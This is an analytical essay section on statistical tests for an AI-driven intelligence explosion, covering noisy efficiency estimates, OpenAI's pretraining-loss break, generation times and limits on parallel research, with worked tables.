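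In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus instead looked for signs of a singularity in current statistics. If information technology can replace labour easily enough to cause a singularity, productivity growth should speed up and capital should take a rising share of income. People should also spend a rising share of their money on information goods as these become cheaper. He found most of these signs missing and concluded that a singularity was not near. Newer data would not change his result for productivity, since US total factor productivity rose by only 0.8 percent in 2025. But these tests can detect an explosion only after it reaches the wider economy, so they could all stay negative even if an AI company had automated all of its own research.

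### How much acceleration a noisy measure can hide

Measures of AI software should react sooner, but they are imprecise. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The table compares this path with steady growth that doubles efficiency every 4.5 months.

| Month | Efficiency, steady growth | Efficiency, accelerating growth | Ratio | Pace of the accelerating path, compared with its start |
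|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 13 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 58 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 17 | 14 | 400 | 29 | 10.7 |

If measurements of efficiency could be wrong by a factor of two, the paths would be hard to tell apart until about month 12. In an explosion, progress by then would be almost three times as fast as at the start, and only five months later it would be ten times as fast as at the start.

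Existing measurements are less precise than that. Ho and co-authors estimate a halving time of 8.4 months for language models, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of the interval is 3.2 times the bottom, which is about the same as the threefold shortening of the doubling time over four doublings on the accelerating path. Starting from 4.5 months, those four doublings take just over a year.

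This is only a rough gauge because the interval describes one average over 11 years, whereas a proper test compares two periods. Suppose a forecaster had an independent estimate for each period, each as precise as the published one.

1. On a logarithmic scale, an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a standard error of about 0.29.
2. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.29 × √2, or about 0.42.
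3. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, it has to exceed 1.96 × 0.42, or 0.82.
4. A logarithmic difference of 0.82 means that the halving time has fallen to 44 percent of its earlier length. At 76 percent per doubling, that takes three doublings.

To detect the acceleration from a single doubling, the forecaster would need errors about a third as large, or an interval of roughly 6.9 to 10.2 months around the estimate of 8.4. If the errors came only from having too few models, reducing them that much would take nine times as many models, or about 2,000 in each period instead of 231, and developers do not release models that quickly.

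Repeated measurement by a consistent method would help more. If a method always overstates the halving time by 30 percent, the error cancels when the forecaster compares two periods. AI companies may already have suitable data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow much less in a few months than in a decade, so less of the gain from larger scale would be mistaken for software progress. He asks companies to publish the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on the pace of algorithmic improvement and the extent of automation, to detect the start of an explosion.

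METR's time horizon looks more promising on this count. ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10 percent in its doubling time, which is smaller than the 24 percent difference between successive doublings on the accelerating path, where each takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent but hardly affected the trend. However, these checks cover errors in the human task times, not the small number of AI systems or the choice of tasks. A doubling of the time horizon also need not correspond to a doubling of efficiency, so the 76 percent figure cannot be applied directly to time horizons.

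### One speed-up or several

Even a clear acceleration may come from a single change of method. The speed-up Epoch AI found on three of four measures came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. On the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, a straight line fitted best. That test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted.

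In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) later applied this explanation to METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the pace of OpenAI's progress about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its speedup.

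Suppose OpenAI's rate of progress rose from 10 to 20 index points a year and Anthropic's from 12 to 24. If OpenAI led the industry first and Anthropic led it later, the best available system would have improved by 10, then 20, then 24 points a year. The final rate is 2.4 times the first, but an observer who saw two reports of doubled progress might conclude that it was four times the first. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, and coding agents need not have caused its speed-up.

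If a change of method caused the break, Anthropic's progress should now follow a new straight line. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, the trend should keep curving upwards as automation spreads, unless some other constraint slows it.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, presents recent evidence from a different measure, the company's record of pretraining loss, or error in predicting text. Pachocki argues that predicting data better is equivalent to compressing it better, and that most other AI methods harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

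In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in a text, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then average the results. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 2.15, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

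OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the results. On this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of roughly four to ten.

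#### Converting loss into computation

A sevenfold rise in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that research is seven times as fast. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero. Researchers usually describe the approach to the floor with the equation

L = E + k · C^(−α)

L is the loss, E is the floor, C is effective compute, and k and α are constants. Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as effective compute grows. Suppose this part is 0.6, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and α is 0.089, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for an early Transformer. The loss then falls by 0.11 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.07 in the third. So when effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss falls more slowly each year. For the loss to fall by the same amount every year, effective compute would have to grow by a larger factor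 each year.

The equation can also be used to translate the break, roughly, into growth in effective compute. The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow in a year to produce each rate of decline. It assumes a starting loss of 0.90, close to that of GPT-4o, and again uses an α of 0.089.

| Floor | Annual growth needed at the old rate | Annual growth needed at the new rate |
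|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 260-fold |

Before 2026, OpenAI's pretraining progress was well below the industry's rate of tenfold a year at any of these floors. With a floor of zero, the new rate would be close to the industry's normal pace, so the break could be a recovery from a slump, but with a floor of 0.5, the new rate would be far above any seen before.

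The growth estimate depends on the exponent, α, as much as on the floor. Gundlach and colleagues measured α in small experiments on ordinary text, and its value for OpenAI's code may be different. If α were twice as high, the growth would be 16-fold instead of 260-fold. OpenAI could estimate the exponent and the floor by training models of several sizes with the same method. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training computation instead of time, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs alone.

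#### Rival causes

AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better training methods. The pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, the company could use the computing power it had accumulated to train larger models in quick succession. Outsiders think a large training run takes three or four months, which would fit in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw does not claim to be certain of this account, but regards it as the leading explanation.

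The earlier record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through reinforcement learning and other training whose effects the loss does not measure.

Better data could also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on benchmarks because they considered loss on a fixed text misleading when the training data differ. OpenAI's record compares models by their loss on a fixed text,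 the company's own code. If the newer models were simply trained on more code, they would predict that text better without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as a likely source of future gains.

Part of the pattern may be a measurement error. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 300 tokens under the old system and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 270 in total. If the new system splits the passage into 270 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.00. That increase is equal to more than four years of improvement at the old rate, even though the model is no worse. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later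 break, but it could not explain why the loss began to fall quickly in February 2026. The sample of code is also small. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, while Mowshowitz doubts it.

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own index began rising faster at that point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays nearly flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different texts, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Still, a recovery from problems specific to OpenAI would explain the difference between the companies more easily than AI assistance,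 which both use heavily.

The next year should provide a better test of whether a feedback loop is under way. A company's loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its delayed research and spare computing power, whereas a feedback loop should keep the loss falling quickly without an equally large increase in hardware or staff. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

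The measure may become less informative if companies use it to set limits. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic has warned that limits on pretraining would encourage companies to seek more of their gains from reinforcement learning. AI could then keep advancing quickly while the loss stayed the same.

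### Growth that speeds up without exploding

Even if better data showed beyond doubt that the doubling time was shrinking, a forecaster would still need to know whether the pattern will continue. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date, but Ord shows that this result comes from the equation's particular form. If the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, growth is doubly exponential. A then eventually overtakes any exponential but stays finite at every date.

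These two equations would be hard to tell apart using early data. The next table gives the length of successive doublings in months, with the constants chosen so that the first two match.

| Doubling | Growth rate rises with a power of A | Growth rate rises with the logarithm of A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2.0 |
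| Ninth | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Twentieth | 0.02 (about 18 hours) | 0.65 (about 20 days) |

The third doublings differ in length by only 6 percent, and no existing measure of efficiency could detect a difference that small, even though A has risen eightfold by then. But on the first path A becomes infinite before the end of month 19, while on the second it takes 30 months to double 20 times and never becomes infinite.

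Ord concludes from such cases that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth, because that depends on how the growth rate behaves at every future level of A. He still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion. Forecasters can strengthen the inference only by assuming a form for the equation, and they have to defend that assumption separately.

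#### The time around the loop

Ord's larger objection is that differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous. AI research takes time to go once around the feedback loop, for example by designing and training a successor, and Ord calls this the generation time. Real AI systems improve in steps, and if each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year. A then stays finite, however large the gain from each step.

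Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. The gains can get smaller and still add up without limit, for example if the nth step adds 1/n. But if the nth step takes 1/n years, the total time also grows without limit, so no singularity occurs even if every step multiplies A enormously.

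An early model by Ray Solomonoff (1985) shows how much depends on the minimum time per generation. In the model, digital researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If no generation could take less than three months, which is about how long Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take today, the doublings would stop getting faster once they reached that length.

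| Generation | Length without a minimum | Length with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 3 weeks | 3 months |

For the first 45 months, both versions produce the same data. After that, the version with the minimum grows exponentially, sixteenfold a year. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the first four generations would find a perfect fit and predict a singularity three months later.

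Doubling times cannot show this limit in advance. They can fall towards zero because each generation brings larger gains, even if the generations never get shorter. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Across feedback loops, these times range from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for a new chipmaking technology. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the process, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

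He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as automation shortens the generation time, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off. A hyperbola would fit data from the accelerating period well, but forecasters could infer little from those data about how fast the later exponential growth would be. This argument limits forecasts of a singularity more than forecasts of danger, since sixteenfold growth a year could be overwhelming even if growth never became infinite.

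#### The number of researchers who can work at once

Trammell proposes that research speed has a ceiling, another limit that past data may not reveal. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work in parallel. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that current tools let people or AI systems use at once.

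His three possible outcomes can be translated into the idea production function. This example uses a duplication parameter λ of 1 and a difficulty parameter β of 0.72, which keep the ratio from Chan and colleagues' estimates, and assumes that research inputs grow in proportion to A.

- If the amount of effort that tools can accommodate grows at least as fast as A, the limit never matters. Each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last.
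- If this amount grows 0.85 percent for each 1 percent rise in A, growth still explodes once the limit takes effect, but each doubling takes 91 percent as long as the last.
- If it grows 0.72 percent for each 1 percent rise in A, every doubling takes the same time. Automation may have raised the growth rate, but the growth rate no longer increases.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of tools for coordinating them. If so, models with and without his limit fit the historical record equally well, and their predictions differ only when automation suddenly supplies millions of researchers. The record can still provide evidence against an explosion. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, neither model predicts an explosion with fixed inputs. In Trammell's model, software improving faster than research inputs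 grow is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

AI researchers may coordinate much better than people because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the limit greatly at first, but a single large jump does not show that the limit will keep rising. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. However, developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

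Unlike most of the limits in this debate, this one can be tested experimentally before an explosion begins. Trammell proposes giving teams of AI agents of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Because every team starts from the same point, differences between them would reflect duplication and coordination rather than ideas getting harder to find over time. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises. If a thousand agents achieved barely more than a hundred did, and new tools hardly helped, forecasts that multiply the number of AI researchers would be much less convincing.

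### Matching measures to tests

| Measure | Test it can support | What could mislead the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| World population and output over centuries | Whether growth sped up as the world economy grew | Guesswork in the early data; a few separate jumps |
| GDP and total factor productivity | Whether a speed-up has reached the wider economy | Slow-growing sectors; delays in adopting AI |
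| Patents and papers | Whether more research effort brings more recorded ideas | Filing habits; AI-written papers |
| Software progress relative to growth in research inputs | Whether to rule out an explosion on fixed inputs | The choice of inputs; limits to parallel research |
| Algorithmic efficiency, measured every few months | Whether doubling times are shrinking | Wide error margins; gains that depend on larger training runs |
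| METR's time horizon | Whether progress on checkable tasks has changed pace | A single change in training methods; too few long tasks |
| Capabilities indices, company by company | Whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up | Companies changing methods at different times |
| Pretraining loss, plotted against training computation | Whether better methods or data, and not only larger runs, lowered the loss | An unknown floor; changes in tokens or training data |
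| Generation time | Whether the feedback loop itself is getting shorter | A minimum that has not yet taken effect |
| Progress by AI teams of different sizes | How much additional AI researchers speed up research | Small test problems that differ from frontier research |
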